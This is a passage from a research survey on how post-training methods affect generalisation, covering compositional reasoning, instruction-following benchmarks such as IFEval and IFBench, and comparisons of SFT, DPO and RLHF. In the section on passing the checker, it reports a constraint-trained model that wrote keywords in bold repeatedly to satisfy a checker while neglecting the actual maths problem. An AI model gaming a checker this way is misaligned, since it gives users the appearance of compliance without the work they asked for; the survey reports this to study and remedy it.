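| Experiment | Familiar test | Unfamiliar test | Carried-over gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger logic puzzles | +61 | +53 | 0.87 |
| More complex geometry | +31 | +8 | 0.26 |
| Matrix rank, new method required | +56 | −30 | −0.54 |

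In exploratory tests, the model was trained on complexity levels 1 and 2 and tested on level 3. It kept most of its gain on logic puzzles but much less in geometry. Improvement also shrank at higher levels. For highest common factors, accuracy on level 5 stayed at 3% even after training on levels 1 to 4. Training a model of this size on level 5 would show whether those problems were too hard for it.

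Training on separate skills often raised scores on each of them greatly, in one case by nearly 70 points, but scores on problems that combined two skills usually rose by only a few points. Scores on problems that combined common factors and polynomials did not rise at all. Some of these problems may need more than the two trained skills. In the example above, the common factor is $x^2 + 1$, which has no real roots, so a model that compared only the real roots of each polynomial would miss it. Two closely related pairs of skills gained more, by 7.5 and 15 points, but these gains mostly shrank or vanished when the researchers replaced one or both skills in training.

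Scores on the transformative tests mostly stayed near zero. One rose by 10 points, but only because the old method still worked on some simpler problems. Scores near zero can't show whether a model failed because the problems were hard or because they were new, since it might fail them even after training on them.

The matrix rank result is much more informative. The model solved 70% of the unfamiliar problems before training and about 40% afterwards. Difficulty can't explain the drop, because the problems were the same both times. The most likely explanation is that training strengthened a method that worked on the training problems and made the model less likely to use the one the unfamiliar problems needed. But this was one of seven transformative experiments, and these results come from a small model with little training, so they don't establish a general limit on reinforcement learning.

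#### Why accuracy falls on harder problems

Sun, Hu and colleagues also tested four leading models from early 2025 on increasingly complex problems, and the models' scores fell from near 100% to near zero. The researchers then had o4-mini label the steps in DeepSeek-R1's wrong solutions to matrix rank problems. From the lowest to the highest level of complexity, the share of the text spent on calculation fell from about 65% to below 40%, while the share spent guessing the answer rose. The calculations became more accurate, so R1's scores on these problems fell partly because it increasingly guessed instead of calculating, and not only because arithmetic slips accumulated, as in the 98% example.

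### Learning operations separately or together

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, September 2026) includes stronger controls. It compares training on single operations with training on sequences of them. The tasks use data structures, which are ways of organising information in a program. For example, a model might start with the list 1, 2, 3 and have to insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0, then insert 5 at position 1. Counting positions from 0, the result is 2, 5, 4, 3.

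One copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on single operations and another on sequences, for the same number of steps. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems went up to 30. Single-operation training often improved performance on single operations but did little for sequences. Sequence training improved performance on sequences substantially and did about as well as single-operation training on single operations.

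One copy learned to do the sequences, so they were not simply too hard for the base model. However, each sequence contained several operations, so that copy also had more practice at the individual operations. This matters less for the most complex task, which was to split a list into branches, process each one and merge the results. All the models were already near-perfect on its separate operations, so more practice on those could hardly have helped. On the full task, the score of the copy trained on single operations still fell to almost zero as the problems grew.

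#### A bound that covers both causes

The study gives a theoretical explanation. If $\epsilon$ is the model's error rate on single operations, drawn as they were in training, the chance of a wrong final answer to a problem with $T$ operations satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{wrong answer}) \le C_T\,\epsilon$$

Each situation the model could face consists of an operation and its input. Each situation has a ratio, which is the average number of times it arises in a correct solution divided by its share of the training data. $C_T$ is the largest of these ratios.

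If training covers situations in the same proportions as the long problems, $C_T$ equals $T$. With an error rate of 1% and 30 operations, the chance of failure is then at most 30%. $T$ reflects difficulty, since longer problems allow more mistakes, and any excess of $C_T$ over $T$ reflects novelty. If a situation makes up 0.1% of the training data but arises once in every long problem, the ratio is 1,000 and the bound no longer guarantees anything. The model may still succeed, because the formula gives only an upper limit on the chance of failure.

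#### Shifted structures and unseen skills

The researchers then tested the sequence-trained model on data with a different structure. One task was to build a binary search tree, in which smaller values branch left and larger ones branch right. The researchers changed the order of the values to make the trees more balanced or more lopsided than those in training. In another task, which connected numbers that were far enough apart, they changed the required distance to make the networks denser or sparser.

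The trained model beat the base model on every version. Its advantage was largest on balanced trees and smaller on lopsided ones. Both differed from the training data, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the smaller gain. The researchers suggest that lopsided trees are harder to build because the model has to keep track of more levels.

Training on the simpler tasks helped only a little, however, with two tasks that required a new skill. One replaced ordinary search trees with a version for points on a plane, where the model also has to split the points along a chosen dimension. The other used straight-line distances between points instead of differences between numbers. Training directly on these tasks helped much more, so the model was capable of learning them but had lacked the new skill. Gains were also modest when the researchers presented the original tasks as stories about clinic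 appointments or space travel, but the study compares those results only with the base model, which makes them harder to interpret.

#### Reinforcement learning compared with SFT

The researchers also trained a model with SFT on step-by-step solutions. They wrote templates for the solutions, and a program filled in the values for each problem. This model did well on problems of the lengths it had trained on but much worse on longer ones. Performance dropped less on longer problems for the model trained with reinforcement learning.

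Both models faced the same longer problems, so comparing them controls for difficulty, which looking at a single model's falling score does not. But their training differed in more than the method, because the SFT model learned to imitate one fixed style of solution, while the other model could keep any approach that led to correct answers. A fairer test of SFT would also include training on varied solutions that show the model checking its work and correcting mistakes.

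## Instruction following with constraints absent from training

The blue-sky prompt asks for an explanation in fewer than 50 words that does not use the word "light". Most chatbots have been trained on many examples of word limits and forbidden words. A researcher can test whether a model has learned to follow rules in general, or only the kinds it was trained on, by keeping the request and changing the rule, for example by requiring each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. A short program can check the new rule as easily as the old ones, so the comparison needs no human or LLM judge.

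### How IFEval marks a response

Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced IFEval in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). Its 541 prompts use 25 types of constraint, including word limits, required and forbidden keywords, all-lowercase text and a set number of bullet points. *IndicIFEval* (2026), a version for 14 Indic languages, describes the data format. Each item holds the prompt, a list of its constraint types, and their values. The item for the blue-sky prompt would list a word limit with the value "less than 50" and a forbidden word with the value "light". The marking program runs one short function for each type.

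IFEval has four scores, a strict and a loose version of each of two accuracy measures. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the response meets every constraint, while instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints met. If a prompt sets a word limit and bans the word "light", a response that keeps to the limit but uses "light" scores zero on the first measure and one out of two on the second.

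Each measure has a strict and a loose version. Strict marking checks the response as written. Loose marking also accepts a response that passes after the program removes the first or last line, or formatting marks such as asterisks. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives an example in which a correctly formatted answer preceded by the line "Sure, here is the answer:" fails strict marking but passes loose marking. Loose marking can be too generous. For example, a 55-word reply with eight words on its last line would pass a 50-word limit. Papers differ in which score they report, so two IFEval results are not always comparable.

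Developers can use the same 25 functions to make training data. They add constraints from IFEval's list to ordinary requests, collect responses that pass, and train the model to imitate them or reward it for producing them. Lambert and colleagues made 14,973 prompts for RLVR this way in *Tülu 3* (2024), in addition to the constrained instructions in their persona data. The model can then practise every rule the test checks without seeing a test prompt, so a search for overlapping text may find nothing. The earlier experiment with the persona data showed that such practice can raise the IFEval score by 19 points without helping the model follow new constraints.

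### Tests made from new rules

For IFEval-OOD, Lambert and colleagues collected 52 constraints that are not in IFEval. Some came from researchers they asked for ideas, and the rest came from their own team. One category consists of complete prompts, such as a request for a product table in comma-separated format. They combined each of the other constraints with ten prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

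Annotators then checked that each request was compatible with its constraint. For example, a request to paraphrase one sentence with no names in it conflicts with a requirement to use at least 23 different names. If fewer than five prompts remained for a constraint, the researchers added more by hand.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a larger version with 58 constraints and 300 prompts. IFBench comes from the same institute and includes all six of the example constraints printed in *Tülu 3*, so some of its rules had been public since 2024. Its WildChat prompts had not appeared in that collection's public release. Annotators again checked every pairing of prompt and constraint.

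#### One prompt and its checker

An IFBench-style version of the blue-sky prompt would be: "Explain why the sky is blue. Begin every word with the letter that comes after the previous word's first letter, and go back to A when you reach Z." A simplified checker needs only a few lines of Python:

```python
def follows_alphabet(response):
    letters = [word[0].lower() for word in response.split()]
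    for a, b in zip(letters, letters[1:]):
        if (ord(b) - ord(a)) % 26 != 1:
            return False
    return True
```

The function takes the first letter of each word and compares it with the next word's. `ord` turns a letter into a number, and taking the remainder after division by 26 allows A to follow Z. "Air bounces cobalt daylight everywhere" passes, but "Air scatters blue light most" fails at the second word. The first answer would fail strict marking but pass loose marking if the model put "Sure, here it is:" on a line above it.

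#### How much of the drop is overfitting

Models score far lower on the new constraints than on IFEval's. Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4 on IFEval, 24.3 on IFEval-OOD and 28.9 on IFBench. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 88.0 on IFEval and 34.5 on IFEval-OOD. When IFBench came out in 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50 on it. Both research teams conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's list of constraints.

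The drop alone cannot establish this, because the new constraints may also be harder. For people and models alike, writing in alphabetical order is harder than staying under 50 words, and Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately included challenging constraints. Neither team compared the new constraints with familiar ones of equal difficulty.

A better test is to train on IFEval's constraints and measure how both scores change. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this with DPO in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*. They trained on data made from 433 of IFEval's prompts and tested on the remaining 108.

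| Model | IFEval, before → after | IFBench, before → after | Carried-over gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.2 → 90.7 (+19.5) | 26.5 → 32.0 (+5.5) | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 80.6 → 88.0 (+7.4) | 22.5 → 36.4 (+13.9) | 1.9 |

Qwen's result fits the overfitting account, but Llama's does not. Llama had less room to improve on IFEval, which inflates its ratio, but its 13.9-point rise on IFBench is substantial regardless.

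The training data may have helped because it varied the constraints. For each constraint, a language model wrote looser versions, versions that partly overlapped with the original, and versions incompatible with it. For example, "fewer than 50 words" might become "fewer than 80", "between 40 and 60" or "more than 60". Training on IFEval's constraints can improve performance on other constraints, at least with some models and some ways of preparing the data.

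### What kind of practice helps with new constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues studied this question with reinforcement learning. They wrote 29 new training constraints, each with a checker, and used them alongside IFEval's 25. They made each prompt by adding one or more constraints to a request from Tülu 3's SFT data, avoiding contradictory combinations. They trained with GRPO and based the reward on how many constraints the response met. Most experiments started from the DPO checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B.

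Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt gave better results than training with up to three, although IFEval's prompts contain at most three constraints and IFBench's at most two. A prompt with six constraints gives more practice than a prompt with one, so the benefit may not come from learning to combine constraints.

The researchers also varied how many of IFEval's constraints they included with the 29 new ones. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, but IFBench scores depended much less on how many they used.

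Another experiment changed the numbers inside the constraints. For example, N in "at most N sentences" might range from 20 to 40 in training and from 1 to 20 in the test. Models trained on a range separate from the test's consistently did worse on IFEval than models trained on the test's range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test's values did as well as those trained on the test's range, and often better. Evidently, the models had not learned to apply the rule equally well to any number. Developers can largely avoid this problem by training on a wide range.

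The researchers then left whole categories of constraint out of training. Leaving out length limits or keyword rules lowered the IFEval score most. Leaving out rules about capital letters or about formats such as bullet points barely affected the score, which still reached 89.65. However, the model already scored 82.9 on capital letters and 94.2 on formats before this training, compared with 68.6 on length limits. It had less room to improve on capital letters and formats, so the small effect of leaving them out may not show generalisation from one category to another.

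#### DPO and reinforcement learning on the same prompts

A checker can also sort responses into good and bad ones for DPO. Pyatkin and colleagues collected responses from five models and paired a response that met every constraint with one that broke at least one constraint. This gave 31,751 prompts, on which they trained with either DPO or GRPO.

| Starting model | Method | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
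| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | GRPO | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | More DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO had a clear advantage of 9 to 10 points on IFEval. On IFBench, it led the SFT model by only 3.4 points and the DPO model by 1.3, or about four prompts out of 300. The experiment supports GRPO for familiar constraints but provides little evidence about which method generalises better.

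DPO also needs at least one correct response to each prompt. The five models met all the constraints only 6 to 26% of the time. Of the prompts the models got completely right, 54% had a single constraint and only 2% had five, so the paired data probably contained too many easy prompts. GRPO can use prompts that have no correct response yet, if the model sometimes meets some of the constraints.

#### The final results

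The table shows the main model trained with GRPO, along with a variant that also used a reward model.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO (the starting point) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| Finished Tülu 3, for comparison | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 | 68.2 |
| After GRPO on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |
| After GRPO with a reward model added | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 | – | – |

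Pyatkin and colleagues report an improvement from 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench. The 45.9 is probably a mistake, because three of their tables give 44.6 instead, and one of them lists 45.9 for a model trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The gains from the actual starting point are 11.1 points on IFEval and 19.1 on IFBench.

A model trained to reason before answering did even better on new constraints. The researchers trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model, from which Tülu 3 8B was built, with a prompt that told it to think first. It scored 54.1 on IFBench, about 10 points higher than the trained Tülu model, but scored lower than that model on IFEval, at 88.2. The two runs also differed in their starting point and permitted length, so the comparison doesn't show whether reasoning caused the gain.

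#### How new the test constraints were

The researchers separated the training constraints from the test constraints to prevent contamination, but some closely resemble each other.

| Training constraint | IFBench constraint |
|---|---|
| Put a keyword at a given position in a given sentence | The same |
| Include a palindrome | Include at least ten palindromes, each with five or more characters |
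| Use one keyword once and another twice | Use four keywords once, twice, three times and five times |
| Copy the text between two character positions | Copy the text between two word positions |
| Do not repeat any word | Do not repeat any word more than a set number of times |

Most of these pairs test whether a model can follow a harder or slightly different version of a rule it was trained on. This is a weaker form of generalisation than following a rule unlike any in training. The keyword-position rule tests only whether the model can apply a rule from training to a new request.

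The largest improvement was in IFBench's "words" category, which rose from 7.0 to 48.1. That category includes the keyword-position rule, but also constraints with no close match in training, such as writing in alphabetical order and using only words whose lengths are prime numbers. Scores for each constraint would show how much of the improvement came from rules the model had been trained on.

### Passing the checker and neglecting the task

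The alphabet checker accepts both "Air bounces cobalt daylight everywhere" and "Ants bake cakes during earthquakes". If a developer rewards only meeting the constraint, both sentences earn the same reward, so training does not favour the one that explains the sky.

Pyatkin and colleagues give an extreme example from a model trained too heavily on constraints. The prompt was a problem about how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise its profit, with added requirements for at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, five uses of "interview" and several other keywords. The correct answer is a cut of 19.6 yuan per pot, for a daily profit of 10,404 yuan. The model instead wrote the keywords in bold over and over.

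The main reason is unlikely to be that the model can't do mathematics, because training on constraints hardly changed its GSM8K score (see the results table). The training changed which part of the request the model prioritised, and a skill benchmark that checks only the constraint would count this as an improvement.

The training also damaged performance on ordinary requests, with the AlpacaEval 2 score falling from 33.5 to 21.3. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate responses to IFEval and IFBench prompts without seeing the constraints, and it rated those written before the training higher. These ratings are harder to interpret, because a response that obeys an odd rule will often look worse to a judge that can't see the rule.

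The attempted remedy was to add a reward model that scores the response as a whole. If $V$ is the reward from the checkers and $S$ is the reward model's score, the combined reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose a prompt has one constraint and passing it earns 1. A good response that passes gets 2, a string of keywords that passes gets 0.5, and a good explanation that breaks the constraint gets 0. The keywords now earn less than a good response that passes, but still more than a helpful response with a small mistake.

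This change restored most of the AlpacaEval 2 score, which reached 31.6, but the score on the new constraints in IFBench rose only to 30. That is nearly 15 points lower than the model trained on constraints alone, a large difference, although Pyatkin and colleagues describe the model as only slightly worse at following instructions. Part of the difference may come from other changes to the training settings, such as using half as many attempts per prompt.

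### Olmo 3 and the ageing of IFBench

The Allen Institute soon used IFBench in developing its own models. Ettinger and colleagues report these scores for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Unlike the Instruct model, the Think models reason at length before answering.

| Olmo 3 32B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, after SFT | 83.9 | 37.0 | 69.1 |
| Think, after DPO | 80.6 | 34.4 | 78.6 |
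| Think 3.0, after 750 steps of reinforcement learning | 89.0 | 47.6 | 74.2 |
| Think 3.1, after 2,300 steps | 93.8 | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| Instruct 3.1, final | 88.8 | 39.7 | 59.8 |

The training data included IFBench's 29 published training constraints. About 30,000 of the 105,000 reinforcement learning prompts tested precise instruction-following, and each had up to five constraints drawn from IFEval's list and IFBench's training list. The SFT data also included constraints from the IFBench project.

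Ettinger and colleagues call IFBench "unseen", in contrast to IFEval. This is accurate for most of its constraints, in the narrow sense that the model had not trained on them. However, the model had trained on constraints that the same institute wrote to accompany the test, and several people worked on both projects. IFBench was also on the regular list of post-training benchmarks. It had become a development benchmark by the definitions used here.

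This makes comparisons with other models uneven. Qwen 3 32B scored 86.5 on IFEval, close to Olmo 3 Think 3.0, but only 37.3 on IFBench. Qwen's developers could not have used the 29 training constraints, because the paper that introduced those constraints also tested the existing Qwen model. Olmo may have scored higher on IFBench because it follows new constraints better, or because it was trained on constraints more like those in the test.

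The rise from 47.6 to 68.1 is easier to interpret because it came from further training on the same dataset, which added no new kinds of constraint. It also shows that a model of this size can satisfy many of the constraints the earlier version failed, so impossible or badly designed constraints can't explain all of the low scores of 2025. Ettinger and colleagues stopped training because they ran out of computing time, and they say that performance was still improving.

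Reasoning again seems to help more with unfamiliar constraints. Think 3.0 and Instruct 3.1 had nearly the same IFEval score, but Think 3.0 led by 7.9 points on IFBench. A model that writes out its reasoning can draft a sentence, count the words and correct it before giving the final version, which is the only part the checker evaluates. However, training for reasoning can also weaken instruction-following. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored only 23.8 on IFBench.

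Olmo's developers tried to keep the model from neglecting the task by mixing constraint prompts with mathematics, code and general chat, using an LLM judge to score the chat. In a smaller experiment, training on constraints alone raised IFEval scores but lowered AlpacaEval scores, while the mixture kept both high. The mixture did not fully solve the problem, since the long run for version 3.1 still lost about 5 points on AlpacaEval 2.

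### Whether checkable constraints are too contrived

Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that some of their constraints may seem contrived, because they used only those that a program could check, which excludes many things that real users ask for. One constraint, which few people would need, requires an answer made only of words with prime-number lengths. The original IFEval paper had already listed more realistic instructions as future work.

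Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) make a stronger criticism in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, arguing that IFEval's designers let the method of checking determine what the test measures. A model can write nonsense and still pass, as long as it avoids commas or a forbidden letter.

The strange rules help test generalisation because a rule that nobody would normally request is less likely to be in the training data than a common one. Users also have requirements that look arbitrary to others, such as the column order in a spreadsheet, and a model that obeys only sensible-sounding rules would be unreliable for such work. Some of the rules in IFBench are ordinary, including those about date formats, answer templates and comma-separated data.

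A more serious difficulty is that following the unusual rules often requires unusual skills. Language models process text in tokens rather than single letters, so counting the letters in each word is harder for them than it seems. A model that fails the prime-number rule may have understood it and tried to obey it. In that case, the low score reflects a weakness in spelling or counting and is poor evidence that the model disregards users' instructions.

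Training on checkable constraints can also modestly improve how well models follow other kinds. Li, Sun and colleagues also tested their models on FollowBench, which uses LLM judges to assess constraints on situation, style and format. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 50.9 to 55.4 after training on IFEval's constraints with DPO, and to 57.5 after training on IFBench's training set.

### Constraints that no program can check

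The alternative is a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt that a judge applies to the response. AdvancedIF, which Meta released in 2025, has expert-written rubrics for more than 1,600 prompts. It covers single requests, instructions from earlier in a conversation, and system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to a model. In one conversation, the user asks early on for a family-friendly karaoke playlist, and the judge has to decide whether a later response still meets that requirement, which a word search could not determine.

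Mehta and colleagues built ComplexConstraints on the same principle for Surge AI, a company that sells expert-written data. The public test, from June 2026, has 75 prompts modelled on professional work, such as scheduling and editing documents. Each prompt has 10 to 40 criteria, some of them unstated. The experts first write down what the user wants and why. For example, if a user summarises a Spanish economics article in fluent Spanish and asks for help with the language, a list of beginner's vocabulary would meet the literal request but miss its purpose.

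The experts also test the LLM judge. They mark a sample response by hand and compare their verdict with the judge's. They then edit the response so that the correct verdict changes, and check whether the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion prohibited alliteration in a poem, and the judge flagged "his heart", so its author had to define alliteration as repeated sounds at the start of stressed syllables.

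On 3 June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score on ComplexConstraints, 40.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 38.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.9%. Newer models have since replaced these. The scores may understate how well the models follow instructions, because a response passes a task only if it meets every criterion. The median task has 19 criteria, and a model that met each one 95% of the time would pass only about 38% of such tasks if its failures were independent. The test is small, so a five-point gap between two models could easily be due to chance.

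#### From single requests to conversations

Mehta and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 separate prompts with rubrics of the same kind. GPT-5-mini judged the responses, and the reward was the fraction of criteria met. On similar prompts left out of training, that fraction rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, which is about what a Qwen3 model roughly 60 times as large achieved without this training.

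The more interesting results come from two tests written by other organisations. One of these, MultiChallenge, tests conversations with several turns, whereas all the training prompts were single requests.

| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, single requests | 34.1 | 40.1 | +6.0 |
| AdvancedIF, instructions from earlier turns | 28.8 | 35.9 | +7.1 |
| AdvancedIF, system prompts | 22.5 | 34.9 | +12.4 |
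| MultiChallenge, remembering instructions | 23.6 | 45.7 | +22.1 |
| MultiChallenge, staying consistent | 33.5 | 44.0 | +10.5 |

The gains were larger on conversations and system prompts than on single requests. Mehta and colleagues suggest that tracking 19 requirements in one prompt uses the same skill as tracking requirements that build up over a conversation. This is plausible, but they did not test it against other explanations. They ran the training only once and report no comparison run with random rewards or a different set of prompts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depended on the rubrics.

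LLM judges are a further source of error. Meta's researchers found that an ordinary LLM judge agreed only moderately with people when applying AdvancedIF's rubrics, with an F1 score of 0.515. (F1 combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, and its maximum is 1.) A judge they trained for the task reached 0.728. Some developers combine LLM judges with programmatic checks. VerIF (Peng et al., 2025), for example, uses both to compute the reward.

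IFBench provides some independent evidence that training on single requests carries over to conversations. In its multi-turn version, the model has already answered a request, and the user then asks for a rewrite that obeys a constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only on single requests and another only on conversations, and the first scored slightly higher on this version, 71.7 against 68.6. The constraint always appears in the user's latest message, though, so the result is not evidence that the model became better at remembering instructions from several turns earlier.

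## Experiments that compare training methods on shifted tests

Researchers can measure how much a training method affects generalisation by training copies of one base model in different ways and giving every copy the same familiar and shifted tests. Because the copies share what the base model learned from web text and take the same tests, any differences between their scores must come from post-training or chance.

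Differences in how well the methods generalise may still come from the data, because each method learns from a different kind. For the pen problem, SFT needs a written solution for the model to imitate, DPO needs a better and a worse solution, and RLVR needs only the answer, £8, to check the model's own attempts. Much of the disagreement about which method generalises best is about whether these differences in data made the comparison unfair.

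### SFT, best-of-N and RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared three methods on LLaMA 7B. The first was SFT. The second was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), here meaning preference tuning of the SFT model with a reward model and PPO. If $s(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the full reward is

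$$R(x,y) = s(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{RL}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}\big)$$

The second term is a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the SFT model.

The third method was best-of-N sampling, in which the SFT model generates N responses (16 here) and the reward model picks one. This method doesn't train the language model any further, so comparing it with RLHF helps show whether a gain comes from the reward model or from the reinforcement learning.

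The researchers trained one set of models to summarise Reddit posts, using about 120,000 examples and 64,000 human comparisons. The familiar test used more Reddit posts and the shifted test used news articles. For instruction-following, they took models that another team had already trained on machine-written requests. They produced new requests by the same procedure for the familiar test, used AlpacaEval as a mild shift, and built a new test, Sequential Instructions, as a larger one. GPT-4 compared every response with a reference answer, and each model's score is the percentage of its responses that GPT-4 preferred.

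#### How they made Sequential Instructions

The training requests came from Self-Instruct, a procedure in which a language model sees a few sample tasks and writes more like them. Kirk and colleagues changed the samples and the prompt. They asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for batches of 20 varied tasks, each with several steps that build on one another and answerable in under 100 words. One resulting task is to sort five emotions into two categories and explain each placement.

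A model can fail such a task by completing only the first step. The set therefore changes how the request is structured but keeps the same kind of author and subject matter as the training data.

#### Results on the shifted tests

RLHF and best-of-16 both scored higher than SFT on every test, familiar or shifted. Best-of-16 scored higher than RLHF on summarisation but lower on instruction-following.

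The methods differ less clearly in their generalisation gaps. All three lost about as much as each other on news articles, and again on AlpacaEval. In direct comparisons with SFT, however, RLHF and best-of-16 had win rates about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar test. RLHF had a much smaller gap than SFT only on Sequential Instructions.

Kirk and colleagues state in their abstract that RLHF generalises better than SFT, particularly when the shift is larger. Their discussion is more careful and calls the results mixed once performance on familiar prompts is taken into account. The discussion is the better summary, because the claim about larger shifts depends mainly on one test, Sequential Instructions. Moving from Reddit posts to news articles was also a difficult shift, and the gap between familiar and shifted prompts was no smaller for RLHF there. Response length may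 also have helped RLHF on Sequential Instructions. Kirk and colleagues note that RLHF models tend to write longer responses, which would make it easier to cover every step and might also lead the judge to rate them higher.

A small human check gives another reason for caution about RLHF's advantage on the shifted test. Two people each compared 25 news summaries from the SFT model and 25 from the RLHF model with the reference summaries. They preferred the model's summary 30% of the time for both models, whereas GPT-4 preferred it 8% of the time for SFT and 24% for RLHF. Only GPT-4 found an advantage for RLHF on this sample, though with 25 articles this could be chance.

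The researchers repeated the summarisation experiment with OPT, an older family of base models, and made the shifts themselves, for example by training on posts of fewer than 245 words and testing on longer ones. At the largest size, 6.7 billion parameters, best-of-N again came first and SFT last on both familiar and shifted posts.

#### The loss of diversity

RLHF also made the summaries more alike. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured how much they differed in wording and meaning, and whether they contradicted one another. For a single post, RLHF summaries varied much less than SFT summaries in wording and meaning. Across different posts, the difference was small. The measure based on contradictions showed no clear difference.

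This loss of diversity matters for any method that relies on several attempts, since 16 nearly identical answers are little better than one. The researchers tried to restore diversity by strengthening the penalty that keeps the model close to the SFT model, but this made the summaries both worse and less diverse. They found no meaningful loss of diversity in their instruction-following models, but the measures may not suit those models' longer responses. The loss is therefore established only for summarisation.

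### Adding DPO, KTO and ORPO

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, extended this design to more methods and to safety. They started from an SFT model trained on the same machine-written requests and applied PPO, DPO and two newer preference-tuning methods, KTO and ORPO. KTO needs only single responses marked as good or bad, not pairs. ORPO trains the model to imitate the preferred response, as SFT does, while also making that response more likely relative to the rejected one.

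All four methods used the same mixture of general requests and safety data. The safety data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of harmful requests with safe and unsafe responses. The familiar safety test came from the same collection, and the shifted tests came from two others, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. Llama 3.1 70B judged the responses, and its safety verdicts matched those of human experts 98.4% of the time.

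The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model accepted at a temperature of 0.1. (Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and 0.1 is close to always taking the likeliest token.)

| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.4 | 57.9 | 91.4 |
| SFT, best of 16 | 13.3 | 54.0 | 88.1 |
| ORPO | 7.4 | 39.0 | 50.1 |
| KTO | 4.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
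| PPO | 6.1 | 18.0 | 0.4 |
| DPO | 1.9 | 12.6 | 2.6 |

None of these models refused more than about 2% of harmless requests at this temperature, so the low figures for PPO and DPO do not come from refusing everything.

On DataAdvisor, the SFT model accepted 91% of harmful requests and the DPO model 3%. However, the SFT model was trained without safety data, which Janiak and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The comparison shows that DPO with safety data produces a safer model than SFT without it, but does not estimate what SFT on the safe responses would have achieved.

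The other four methods can be compared more fairly because they used the same starting model and data. Models trained with them accepted 2% to 7% of requests on the familiar test, but 0.4% to 50% on DataAdvisor. A developer who looked only at the familiar test would have seen little difference between PPO and ORPO. ORPO's training includes imitating safe responses, so its poor result hints that imitation carries over badly to new requests, but its learning rate and other settings also differed from those of the other methods.

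Best-of-16 did little better than plain SFT, even though its reward model was trained on the safety data. If each of the 16 responses had an independent 91.4% chance of accepting the request, about three-quarters of the sets would include at least one refusal. Evidently, either the responses were too similar or the reward model often scored an accepting response above the refusals. Raising the temperature to 1.0 lowered the acceptance rate from 88% to 74%, which suggests that lack of variety was part of the problem.

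It is unclear how much DataAdvisor differs from the training data. PPO accepted fewer requests on DataAdvisor than on the familiar test, so the shifted test was easier for some models. Janiak and colleagues say clearly out-of-distribution safety datasets are hard to find because each aims to cover a broad range of harms. They also adjusted PPO's penalty after seeing false refusals rise on the evaluation set, so that set was partly a development benchmark.

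The choice of training method affected refusals far more than the accuracy of answers to ordinary but unfamiliar requests. Janiak and colleagues write that SFT generalised worst in factual accuracy, but their generalisation gaps on AlpacaEval do not support this. At low temperature, SFT lost 14.1 points, compared with 14.6 for DPO and 17.3 for PPO.

Every model in this study derives from LLaMA 7B, released in 2023, as do the instruction-following models that Kirk and colleagues tested. Both studies also used the same SFT recipe, so they provide little independent confirmation of each other.

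### Why DPO's reward may generalise worse

Preference tuning depends on how well a judgement learned from some responses applies to others. RLHF stores that judgement in a separate reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that reads a whole response and outputs one number. DPO has no separate model, but the trained language model implies a score for any response:

$$s_{\text{DPO}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

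Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before DPO. A response scores well if DPO made it more likely. In theory, the two kinds of reward can express the same preferences.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of reward model in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both on the same set of human or machine judgements and tested how often each gave the preferred response the higher score, first on similar judgements and then on five other sets. They used three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, three training sets and three random seeds.

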